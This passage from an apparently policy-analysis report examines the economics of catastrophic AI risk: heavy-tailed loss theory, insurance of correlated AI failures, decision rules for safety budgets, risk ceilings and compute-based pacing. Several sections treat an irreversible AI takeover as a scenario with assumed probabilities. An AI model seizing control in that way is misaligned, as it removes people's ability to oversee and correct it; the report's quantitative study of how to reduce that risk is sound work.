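But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a single estimate of s implies. If s is known to be 1, the chance that y falls more than 4 below its mean is about 0.003%. If s is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, that chance is about 60 times higher, and the chance that y falls more than 6 below its mean is about 16,000 times higher.

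Weitzman lets s take any positive value and starts with a prior distribution proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means more prior knowledge. After n observations, the probability density of y falls off in proportion to |y|^−(n+k). This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than a normal density. More data make the density fall faster, but it remains a power law however large n becomes.

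The value of an extra unit, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially as y falls, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Suppose there is enough evidence that doubling the size of the fall in y makes it a thousand times less likely. With η at 2, the race looks like this:

| Future consumption, as a share of today's | Probability of falling below it, relative to the top row | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value, relative to the top row |
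|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 100 million | 1 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1/1,000,000,000 | 10 quadrillion | 100,000 |

The product grows without limit further down the table, so E[M] is infinite, but an analyst who stopped at the second row would think the tail was harmless.

Nobody could survive on a ten-thousandth of today's consumption, so the lower rows don't describe a world with living people in it. Weitzman therefore adds a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from a number λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life and measures how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of catastrophe. When η is 2, the minimum is 1 ÷ (1 + λ), and the share of consumption people would give up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is:

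Willingness to pay = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

| λ | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Willingness to pay to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's example. A λ of 100 roughly matches the value of one person's life, measured in years of consumption, but he thinks the value of civilization could be much higher and that nobody can know it to better than a factor of ten. The cap makes the answer finite, but how large it is depends on where the cap is set.

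Weitzman also warns that Monte Carlo simulation can miss the problem because most runs never reach the worst outcomes, even when those outcomes account for most of the expected loss. He recommends sampling them far more often than their probability warrants and modeling losses as large as 99% of consumption or more. This oversampling requires the analyst to reweight the results by the outcomes' actual probabilities.

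### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the conditions hold. A heavy tail alone isn't sufficient, because the value of extra consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption has to shrink slowly enough.

He illustrates the first condition with an asteroid that could hit Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay the $10 trillion however small the chance of a collision, even 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves this way, and few people would want it to. The example is a strong objection to the uncapped theorem but a weaker one to Weitzman's capped version, in which a small enough probability justifies only a small payment.

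For evidence on the second condition, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of country-years. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for declines of at least 15%, but about 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the value of an extra unit would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

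That threshold should be 3. If the probability of consumption falling below c shrinks as c^a, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite once η reaches a. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the density, which is one lower than the slope of the exceedance curve he estimated. Expected well-being itself becomes infinitely negative once η reaches 4. For the largest disasters, the corrected threshold is about 2.4, and its margin of error includes Weitzman's η of 2. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world, whereas a global catastrophe would leave no outside economy to help.

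Nordhaus also objects to how Weitzman estimated the tail for climate change. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies of climate sensitivity. But if one study has 10 observations and a 95th percentile of 0.52, and another has 10,000 observations and a 95th percentile of 0.016, averaging the percentiles gives 0.27, while pooling all the observations gives 0.016. Analysts could make the same mistake by averaging the upper limits that AI experts give. They should combine the experts' distributions before calculating the percentile.

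Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem doesn't imply any particular policy, because an infinite expected loss doesn't show that spending money would reduce it. If no available measure can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are irrelevant to the choice between measures.

### Other utility functions and limits

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews a related objection by Larry Karp and others. They argue that even if the first unit saved for the future is infinitely valuable, people would never save more than half of what they have, because saving half already guarantees them as much in the future as they keep today. Millner replies that this assumes a safe way to store consumption. Cutting emissions only changes the odds of future outcomes, and stored goods would be useless after human extinction.

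He shows that the theorem can apply to policy choices when no safe store exists. Suppose that the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g) and that consumption falls as T^(−γ). Expected well-being is finite only if:

g > 1 + γ × (η − 1)

With g and γ both at 2, expected well-being is finite only if η is below 1.5. If η is higher, a policy that leaves g at 2 leaves expected well-being at minus infinity, so the analyst can't compare the policy with doing nothing.

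Millner thinks the better solution is to replace the utility function. He proposes one of this form:

U(c) = ζ × (ν + c ÷ η)^(1 − η)

The constant ζ sets the scale and sign. If ν is above zero, well-being and the value of an extra unit of consumption are both finite even at zero consumption. In Millner's example, the amount people should give up for a guaranteed future unit varies by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. He suggests that values above 1 might therefore suit heavy-tailed risks.

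With ν at 1 and Millner's η of 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average. Most people would put the ratio far higher. With ν at 0.1, the ratio is about 150, but the result again depends heavily on ν. Conte and Kelly report that some empirical estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative, so the evidence doesn't settle which value to use.

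Millner also shows that society's total well-being can be infinitely negative even when no individual's is. His proof requires that risk aversion have no upper limit across the population, but the most risk-averse people can be very few. Any real population is finite, so the total loss is finite if each person's loss is. A small, very cautious minority could still account for most of that total.

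Economists who set explicit limits on the worst case get very different results. Conte and Kelly describe one climate study in which people should pay 10% of consumption a year to avoid all warming if the minimum possible consumption is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if the minimum is a ten-millionth of today's level. In another, the share stays between 3% and 5% for any maximum warming from 20°C to 50°C, because the study assumes fairly mild damage at high temperatures.

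Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, describes a third analysis, in which Simon Dietz ran the PAGE climate model with losses capped at 99% of consumption. With a very low discount rate, the average harm from a ton of carbon dioxide was $445, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were $21 and $1,862. With a higher discount rate and a higher η, the average was $346. The official US estimate from the same model was about $43. Frank argues that economists who leave such risks out of their advice fail in their duty to be honest about uncertainty.

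Weitzman wanted analysts to decide case by case whether the theorem matters, based on how much theory and data limit the worst outcomes. By this test, it matters less for asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes but thought climate change was more worrying, a judgment he said rested on little more than intuition. For advanced AI, there is little theory and no record of catastrophes to narrow the tail.

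### Evidence from cyber losses

Cyberattacks and software failures provide the closest loss data. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events that each harmed at least two organizations, including four known to have cost about $1 billion or more. Insurance payments exclude costs below the deductible and above the policy limit, so they measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year.

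They report that events ten times as large are five to seven times less likely, which describes the chance of exceeding a given size. Their best-fitting density falls as x^(−1.74), so the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−0.74), a 5.5-fold drop for each tenfold increase in size. (The paper's formula has 10^(−1.74), a 55-fold drop, but its stated result matches 10^(−0.74).) Drops of five- to sevenfold correspond to exceedance exponents between 0.70 and 0.85. These are all below 1, so a pure power law would give an infinite expected loss.

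Henderson and colleagues reach a reassuring conclusion without discussing this consequence. They treat the 2023 MOVEit data breach as a $2 billion event and estimate that events of at least that size happen every 4.2 years on average, and events 100 times as large every 206 years. Insurers have already coped with natural disasters costing $200 billion. But extending the curve and assuming that costs rise in proportion to victims gives an expected yearly loss of about $5 billion if no event can cost more than $200 billion, $10 billion if the limit is $2 trillion, and $19 billion if it is $20 trillion.

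The 206-year average is also misleading. Henderson and colleagues fitted 10,000 curves to resampled data and averaged the waiting times, which had a standard deviation of 621 years. If two equally plausible curves gave waiting times of 50 and 362 years, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average yearly probability would be 1.1%, or once in 88 years. Cost-benefit analysis needs the average probability, so the reported waiting times make large events look rarer than they should.

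Other features of the study suggest smaller losses. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both have finite means, and both fit slightly better than the pure power law, though the difference is not statistically significant. Costs may also rise more slowly than the number of victims. If they rise as the number of victims to the power 0.7, the exponent for dollar losses is 0.74 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.06, just above the 1 needed for a finite mean. People can also limit losses by responding during an attack. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had heard the news shut down their computers before the malware reached them.

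The data mostly concern ordinary cybercrime and software faults. They are a reason to take seriously a tail exponent below 1 for failures that spread through shared technology, but they can't show what the loss distribution looks like for events that kill millions of people.

### Why insurers struggle with correlated AI losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The expected total is $100 million, and if the losses are independent, $210 million will cover the total in more than 999 years out of 1,000. Suppose instead that the companies divide equally among three AI providers, and each provider has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs each of its customers $10 million. The expected total is still $100 million, but in about 3% of years the insurer owes at least $3.3 billion. If keeping that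 much capital available costs 5% a year, it adds about $165 million to annual premiums.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their AI products. A defect in one of these models could therefore harm many policyholders at once. Much of this exposure falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't reflect it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions, which protect them but leave their customers without cover.

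*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on a few foundation models as the one new kind of obstacle to insurance. This dependence violates the condition that losses be independent and makes the largest possible loss hard to bound. Other threats, such as AI systems that invent facts, already have some cover. The study relies on insurers' public statements about their products, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay.

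For AI catastrophes, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return, but they lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in a larger market. Trout and colleagues also warn that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

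Insurance prices are therefore a poor guide to the expected cost of a catastrophe to society. If losses follow the power law with an exponent of 0.8 and a limit of $100 trillion, a policy that pays up to $10 billion has an expected payout of $3.9 billion per disaster, less than 9% of the $46 billion expected loss. The insurer has no reason to study the part of a loss above $10 billion, because someone else will bear it, and no one would survive extinction to collect on a policy against it.

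### Extinction as a limited loss

The loss from extinction has an upper limit if an analysis counts only people now alive. Each person can lose at most the rest of their life, and the value of a statistical life puts a finite price on that loss. People accept dangerous jobs for higher pay, which they would never do if they regarded death as infinitely bad. At the central HHS value of $14.1 million per life, the maximum loss from the deaths of all 340 million Americans is about $4.8 quadrillion. A 1% risk of extinction therefore has an expected loss of about $48 trillion.

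The dismal theorem therefore does not apply to Jones's model, where the loss is a fixed number of years of consumption and the probability can't exceed 100%. But valuing a whole population this way assumes that losing civilization is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which Frank raises as an open ethical question. Any extra value placed on civilization itself would raise the limit on the expected loss, as would outcomes that people consider worse than death.

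Even if losses have an upper limit, a very high limit can greatly increase the expected cost. If the limit in the power-law example is $113 quadrillion, the value of all eight billion lives, the mean loss per disaster rises from $46 billion to about $200 billion, even though only one disaster in 2.8 million would reach that limit.

Counting future people raises the limit much higher. If the population stays constant and the analyst discounts the future by 1% a year, the whole future counts as much as 100 years of today's population. At 0.1% it counts as much as 1,000 years, and at zero there is no limit unless humanity's future is finite.

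Uncertainty about how long humanity will survive can then make the average infinite again. At a constant yearly extinction risk of M, humanity's expected future is about 1 ÷ M years. If M is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 1%, the average of 1 ÷ M is infinite, because values of M close to zero imply very long futures. Conte and Kelly describe the same pattern in pollution, where small uncertainties about a decay rate can produce a heavy tail in the amount that builds up. An analyst can avoid the infinity by excluding values of M below some minimum, but the result will depend on that minimum.

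The loss also depends on how a population is valued. Millner discusses a principle that values a population at N × (U − α), where N is its size, U its average well-being and α the level above which an extra life makes the world better. Extinction sets N to zero, so the loss is the value of the lives that would otherwise have existed. If U is 10 and α is 4, each of those lives counts for 6, compared with 10 if α were zero. A positive α therefore makes the loss smaller but doesn't limit how many lives it includes.

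### What heavy tails mean for safety budgets

An infinite expected loss doesn't justify an infinite budget. A measure that halves the probability of an infinite loss still leaves an infinite expected loss, so its benefit is undefined. Weitzman says his result doesn't mean people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change, and he notes that remedies can have bad tails of their own.

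Once the analyst has set a limit, heavy tails affect which measures to buy as well as how much to spend. The table uses the power law with an exponent of 0.8, counts larger losses as the limit, and shows how much each measure saves per disaster that would otherwise have happened:

| Measure | Disasters prevented | Saving with a $1 trillion limit | Saving with a $100 trillion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
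| Prevents every disaster costing less than $10 billion | 84% | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Halves the number of disasters of every size | 50% | $8.0 billion | $23 billion |
| Stops any loss from growing beyond $100 billion | None | $7.3 billion | $37 billion |

Preventing 84% of disasters would greatly improve incident statistics, but it removes only 5% of the expected loss if losses can reach $100 trillion. Containment, such as keeping critical services from depending on the same AI model, prevents no disasters but saves 16 times as much. A government choosing between containment and halving the number of disasters should pay more for containment if it believes losses could reach $100 trillion, but slightly more for halving the number of disasters if it believes losses can't exceed $1 trillion.

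Budgets for separate catastrophes can't be added together either. In Weitzman's capped example with a λ of 1,000, people would pay 83% of consumption to remove one 0.5% risk. They would pay about 91% to remove two such risks, since they can't spend the same income twice. Conte and Kelly cite a calculation by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck in which society should avert five of seven possible catastrophes, even though each threat raises the value of dealing with the others.

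Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to know the limit. Conte and Kelly note that an economy without carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world GDP in the DICE model. If people should pay at least that much under every plausible limit, the government can choose zero emissions without knowing which limit is right. The same reasoning applies to modest spending on AI safety. If a $10 billion program is worth its cost when the analyst counts only Americans now alive, adding future people can only strengthen the case for it. But if a program is worth its cost only when the loss includes trillions of future people, the case for it depends on the limit, which analysts can't estimate from loss data.

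## Deciding on safety spending without a trusted probability

An official who has to set a safety budget may have two estimates of the risk and no defensible way to choose between them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. These rules can produce different budgets from the same estimates, so choosing a rule is a policy decision.

### One choice under five rules

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 120 years of GDP, roughly the value of the rest of people's lives in Jones's model. The risk is either 0.1%, close to the skeptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, or 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. A government can spend nothing, spend 0.5 years of GDP to halve the risk, or spend 2 years of GDP to remove 80% of it. The total cost of each option is the spending plus the expected loss that remains. If the risk is 5%, halving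 it has a total cost of 0.5 + 2.5% × 120 = 3.5 years of GDP.

All figures in the table are in years of GDP, and lower is better.

| | Spend nothing | Spend 0.5 years | Spend 2 years | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost if the risk is 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 2.02 | Nothing |
| Total cost if the risk is 5% | 6.00 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 2 years |
| Expected value, 5% weight on the high risk | 0.41 | 0.71 | 2.08 | Nothing |
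| Maximin | 6.00 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 2 years |
| Best and worst case, weighted equally | 3.06 | 2.03 | 2.61 | 0.5 years |
| Minimax regret | 2.80 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.5 years |
| Ambiguity aversion, same 5% weight | 1.35 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 0.5 years |

An expected-value calculation needs a weight for each estimate. With a 5% weight on the high estimate, the average risk is 0.345%, and spending nothing is best. The middle option becomes best when the weight passes 15%, and the largest program when it passes 83%. An official who distrusts any exact weight can instead ask whether the high estimate deserves more than the break-even weight of 15%. But weights of 10% and 20% are about equally easy to defend, and they fall on opposite sides of that value.

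### Maximin and catastrophic precaution

Maximin selects the option whose worst case is least bad, regardless of the weights. Here that is the largest program, which costs 3.2 years of GDP if the risk is high.

This result depends on treating the higher risk estimate as the worst case. If the worst case is instead the catastrophe itself, which none of the options rules out, the government would lose 120 years of GDP plus whatever it had spent, so maximin would favor spending nothing.

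Maximin also relies on a judgment about probability, because someone has to decide that 5% is the highest credible risk. At 4%, the middle option would cost 2.90 years of GDP and the largest program 2.96, so the choice would change. It would also change if the largest program delayed AI's economic benefits and the delay cost more than 0.3 years of GDP. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) calls maximin "a blunt tool" for this reason, particularly where precaution is expensive or means giving up large opportunities.

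Farber also describes how Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, came to support versions of it for catastrophes. The mildest version requires regulators to consider catastrophes even when they are highly unlikely. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, and how large a margin depends on what it costs. The strictest has regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein later endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep its use sensible.

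These versions give limited help in the example. An official could consider the 5% estimate, as the mildest version requires, and still spend nothing. The middle option fits the idea of a safety margin, but that idea doesn't determine how large the margin should be. None of the options meets the strictest version, because even the largest program leaves a fifth of the risk.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without an agreed probability. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. If they are right, scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from acting, but the government still has to decide how much to spend.

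### Best cases, regret and ambiguity

The rule called α-maxmin takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

Score = α × cost in the worst case + (1 − α) × cost in the best case

Farber likes this rule because officials can apply it with simple arithmetic. They need to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. The rule also counts the benefits lost through too much caution, which matters for a technology with a very good best case.

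With only two risk estimates, the arithmetic is the same as for expected value, so any α between 15% and 83% leads to the middle option. But α measures an attitude, not a belief, and the rule uses only the highest and lowest estimates. Suppose new evidence gives a third estimate, 1%, a weight of 90% and leaves 5% for each of the other two. The average risk rises to about 1.2%, and the expected-value choice moves from spending nothing to the middle option. The α-maxmin scores don't change. Farber mentions a variant that also includes the average of the better-understood middle cases, but it requires probabilities for those cases.

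Minimax regret compares each option's cost with that of the option that would have been best had the government known the risk, and favors the option whose largest possible excess is smallest. The middle option costs 0.44 years of GDP more than the best option if the risk is low and 0.30 more if it is high. The excess could reach 2.80 years for spending nothing and 1.90 for the largest program, so the middle option is the minimax-regret choice. This choice is less sensitive to the worst case than the maximin choice, because the middle option stays best under minimax regret for any high estimate of the risk between about 1.6% and 9.5%.

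A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. For example, a fourth option might cost 4 years of GDP if the risk is low and 1 year if it is high. The government would reject it because its largest regret is 3.9 years. But its lower cost in the high-risk case raises the middle option's largest regret to 2.5 years. The largest program's largest regret is now 2.2 years, which is lower, so the government switches to that program.

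The remaining rule in the table starts from a well-known experiment. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with equal numbers, whichever color they have to bet on. No single belief about the mixture can explain this, since someone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer red balls than blue should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber thinks this ambiguity aversion can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of the same danger disagree completely, both may be missing something, as if the urn also held green balls.

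The Klibanoff-Marinacci-Mukerji model represents this attitude with a function φ, which gives extra weight to high expected costs:

Score = w × φ(cost if the risk is high) + (1 − w) × φ(cost if the risk is low)

The table uses φ(cost) = cost², then takes the square root of the score to convert it back into years of GDP. An official who puts only 5% on the high risk now chooses the middle option instead of nothing. Raising costs to the seventh power leads the official to choose the largest program, as maximin does. The model separates what people believe from how much they dislike uncertainty, but it still needs a value for w, the number nobody trusted. Farber concludes that this approach works best when people know all the possible models and are unsure only which is correct.

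Analysts can also look for policies that do acceptably well in many situations, without naming a best one. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, they test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and test it again. Redesigning policies could improve the options in the table, since a safety program that expands when warning signs appear might do better than any fixed budget. Farber doesn't expect any one method to suit every case.

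### Risk ceilings

A government can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and require companies to do whatever keeps them below it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such a limit and gave the example "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

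The example is based on a judgment about what the United States could achieve alone, not on weighing costs and benefits. The project supposes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling might reduce this to about 40%. With three leading companies, the project puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

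These figures are consistent only if development still takes 18 months. Three companies that each incur a 1% monthly risk create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%, over that time. If the ceiling slows development by a year, as the project thinks the US lead would allow, the total rises to 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore does little to limit the total risk unless the government also limits how long the danger lasts.

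The project calls the ceiling "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 1% risk spread over the hours in a month is about 14,000 times that limit, and the harm would be far greater than that of an air crash.

### What probability is acceptable

Physicists faced this question before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Critics feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two teams of physicists used astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's long survival, to put upper limits on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to how they interpreted those limits. One team described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the reassurance after Kent's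 criticism.

Kent multiplies each limit by the population to get the expected deaths it allows. The other team's main limit was 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, which still allows 120 expected deaths among six billion people. Kent argues that officials who know only an upper limit should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk equaled it, and doubts that the government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The real risk may well have been zero, as the teams' theoretical arguments suggested, but the astronomical limits alone couldn't show this.

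Kent then compares the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which limits the risk of an event that kills about five people to one in a million per year. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to 10⁻²².

By Kent's arithmetic, the monthly ceiling looks reckless, because if a takeover killed everyone, a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths per company per month. But Kent's own limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would be almost impossible to meet. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, some 50 billion times that limit. A government that adopted Kent's limit would therefore have to ban advanced AI even if it accepted the superforecasters' low estimate.

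Kent accepts part of the objection that these limits ignore benefits. At the current HHS value, 120 deaths would cost $1.7 billion, and some people might think the physics was worth more. The objection is stronger for AI, which could save many lives. Kent replies that benefits can justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible, so supporters have to argue openly that it is worth taking.

Some physicists preferred to compare the collider's risk with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year, and to accept anything smaller. Kent answers that one danger doesn't excuse adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

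### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A strict ceiling could delay AI for years, and a rival country might take the lead in that time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. A regulator might therefore want to promise both a monthly ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both without a lower bound on the productivity of safety research.

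In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. Let h be the monthly hazard of the most advanced system without that knowledge, and c the ceiling. The time needed to make this system safe enough is at least:

Months needed = ln(h ÷ c) ÷ (a × g)

Here g is the fastest possible monthly gain in knowledge, reached when all computing power goes to safety, and a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's baseline. In the example, h is 2.82, which would mean a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0492, or about 1.6% each, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57. With a g of 0.236, this takes at least 17.2 months at baseline productivity.

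The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for full-speed development and 12 for delay. If productivity is below 57% of the baseline (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow their original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so they need only 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%, and can put the rest into safety. Customers get nothing from the companies' computers for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of AI services. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. If productivity is between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy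 could keep both promises.

If the regulator enforces the ceiling anyway, low productivity causes delay. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 25 months at half the baseline productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, it can predict the dates but not the risk. In one such case, where safety research achieves nothing, slowing development raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with each dangerous system.

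The formula follows from Gan's assumptions, but the 57% is a fraction of a baseline that Gan sets by assuming a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan describes the magnitudes as judgments, so the ceiling depends on an unmeasured effectiveness, as Jones's model does. The ceiling also guarantees little on its own, because a hazard at the limit for all 30 months would add up to a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated risks are much lower because the hazard stays below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative risk would address this weakness directly.

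### Limiting computing power instead

Enforcing a ceiling also requires estimates that assessors may not be able to provide. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to show convincingly, even in theory, that a system capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, assessments would rest on unprincipled judgments, and commercial pressure could lead assessors to approve dangerous work. The companies' own standards offer assessors little help. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

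Westover prefers simpler restrictions for now, such as barring AI models less than six months old from AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of their computing power that companies can use to improve AI's capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Auditors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge the probability of an AI takeover. But Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, so the government would still need a plan for using the time.

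*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a companion model to estimate how much such a reallocation might improve safety. The model starts with a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Moving a constant share from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Moving more at the start and less later lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead and customers lose less while computing power is still scarce. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

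Further sacrifices reduce the risk by smaller amounts. From a starting risk of 75%, tripling the loss to customers reduces the risk to about 36%, and then doubling that larger loss reduces the risk only to about 30%, if capability research keeps its share. Gan says these results "describe a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", not estimated probabilities of catastrophe. They depend on the same assumed productivity as the ceiling model, so a regulator shouldn't read the fall from 75% to 51% as a forecast.

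Gan also applies minimax regret to 13 ways safety research might work. In the ten where it doesn't also advance AI's capabilities, committing to one constant division of computing power adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the 11.5% budget, compared with the best constant division tested. A regulator may therefore be able to choose a good division without knowing how productive safety research is. But Gan fixes the sacrifice from customers in advance and doesn't include research that achieves nothing, so the exercise can't show how large that sacrifice should be. If safety work also advances capabilities, the largest regret rises to 5.9 points in Gan's main case, in which customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees.

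### Who should choose the rule

The choice between these rules depends on how much danger the public will accept and what it will give up to avoid it. Technical expertise doesn't settle either question. Farber wants elected or appointed officials to make such value judgments, and favors α-maxmin partly because it presents the choice to them in terms that legislators and journalists can follow. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which included 166 experts, generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

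AI companies have an interest in a lenient rule, even when their leaders support caution. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei's later essay seems to assume a domestic slowdown alone can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years and probably an international agreement. They can't resolve this disagreement without saying what "very small" means, and by Kent's standard even a risk of one in a billion a year would be too high.

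Elected officials should choose the decision rule, with advice from the public and from experts who have no stake in the result. Analysts should show them what each rule implies, and companies should have to supply evidence on how well safety research works, since they have the best access to it. Officials should make the choice in public, since governments have their own interest in winning a race with a rival.

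Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment. An official who waits for the estimates before choosing a decision rule can pick a budget and then find a rule that justifies it. In the example, each of the three budgets is the best choice under at least one rule.

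## How to report the estimates

An official can't apply these decision rules to a single figure. Minimax regret, for instance, requires the cost of every option under each estimate of the risk. Governments already have rules about what analysts should report, but wrote most of them for ordinary regulations.

### US guidance, old and new

Two White House circulars govern most federal cost-benefit analysis. Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule that AI companies must test their models. Circular A-94 covers spending programs, such as a fund for safety research, so it fits more of the proposals in this literature. Both have reverted to older versions. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), by the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced the 2023 text of Circular A-94 with the 1992 text. The restored text, OMB's *Circular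 No. A-94 Revised* (1992), has a section on uncertainty that covers expected values.

OMB also withdrew its 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and brought back the 2003 version. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, date this to February 2025, while Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, gives January. The executive order behind the change came on January 31, which probably explains the difference. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms the return and thinks the 2003 version still provides useful guidance. The White House also still requires cost-benefit analysis. In November 2026, Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quoted two researchers who want tax rules exempted from that requirement.

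| Subject | 2003 version, in force | 2023 version, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distributions | Required for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more | Expected for the same rules "when feasible and appropriate" |
| Outcomes without usable probabilities | Present plausible scenarios, and consider more research before making the rule | Present plausible scenarios, and consider what waiting for evidence would be worth |
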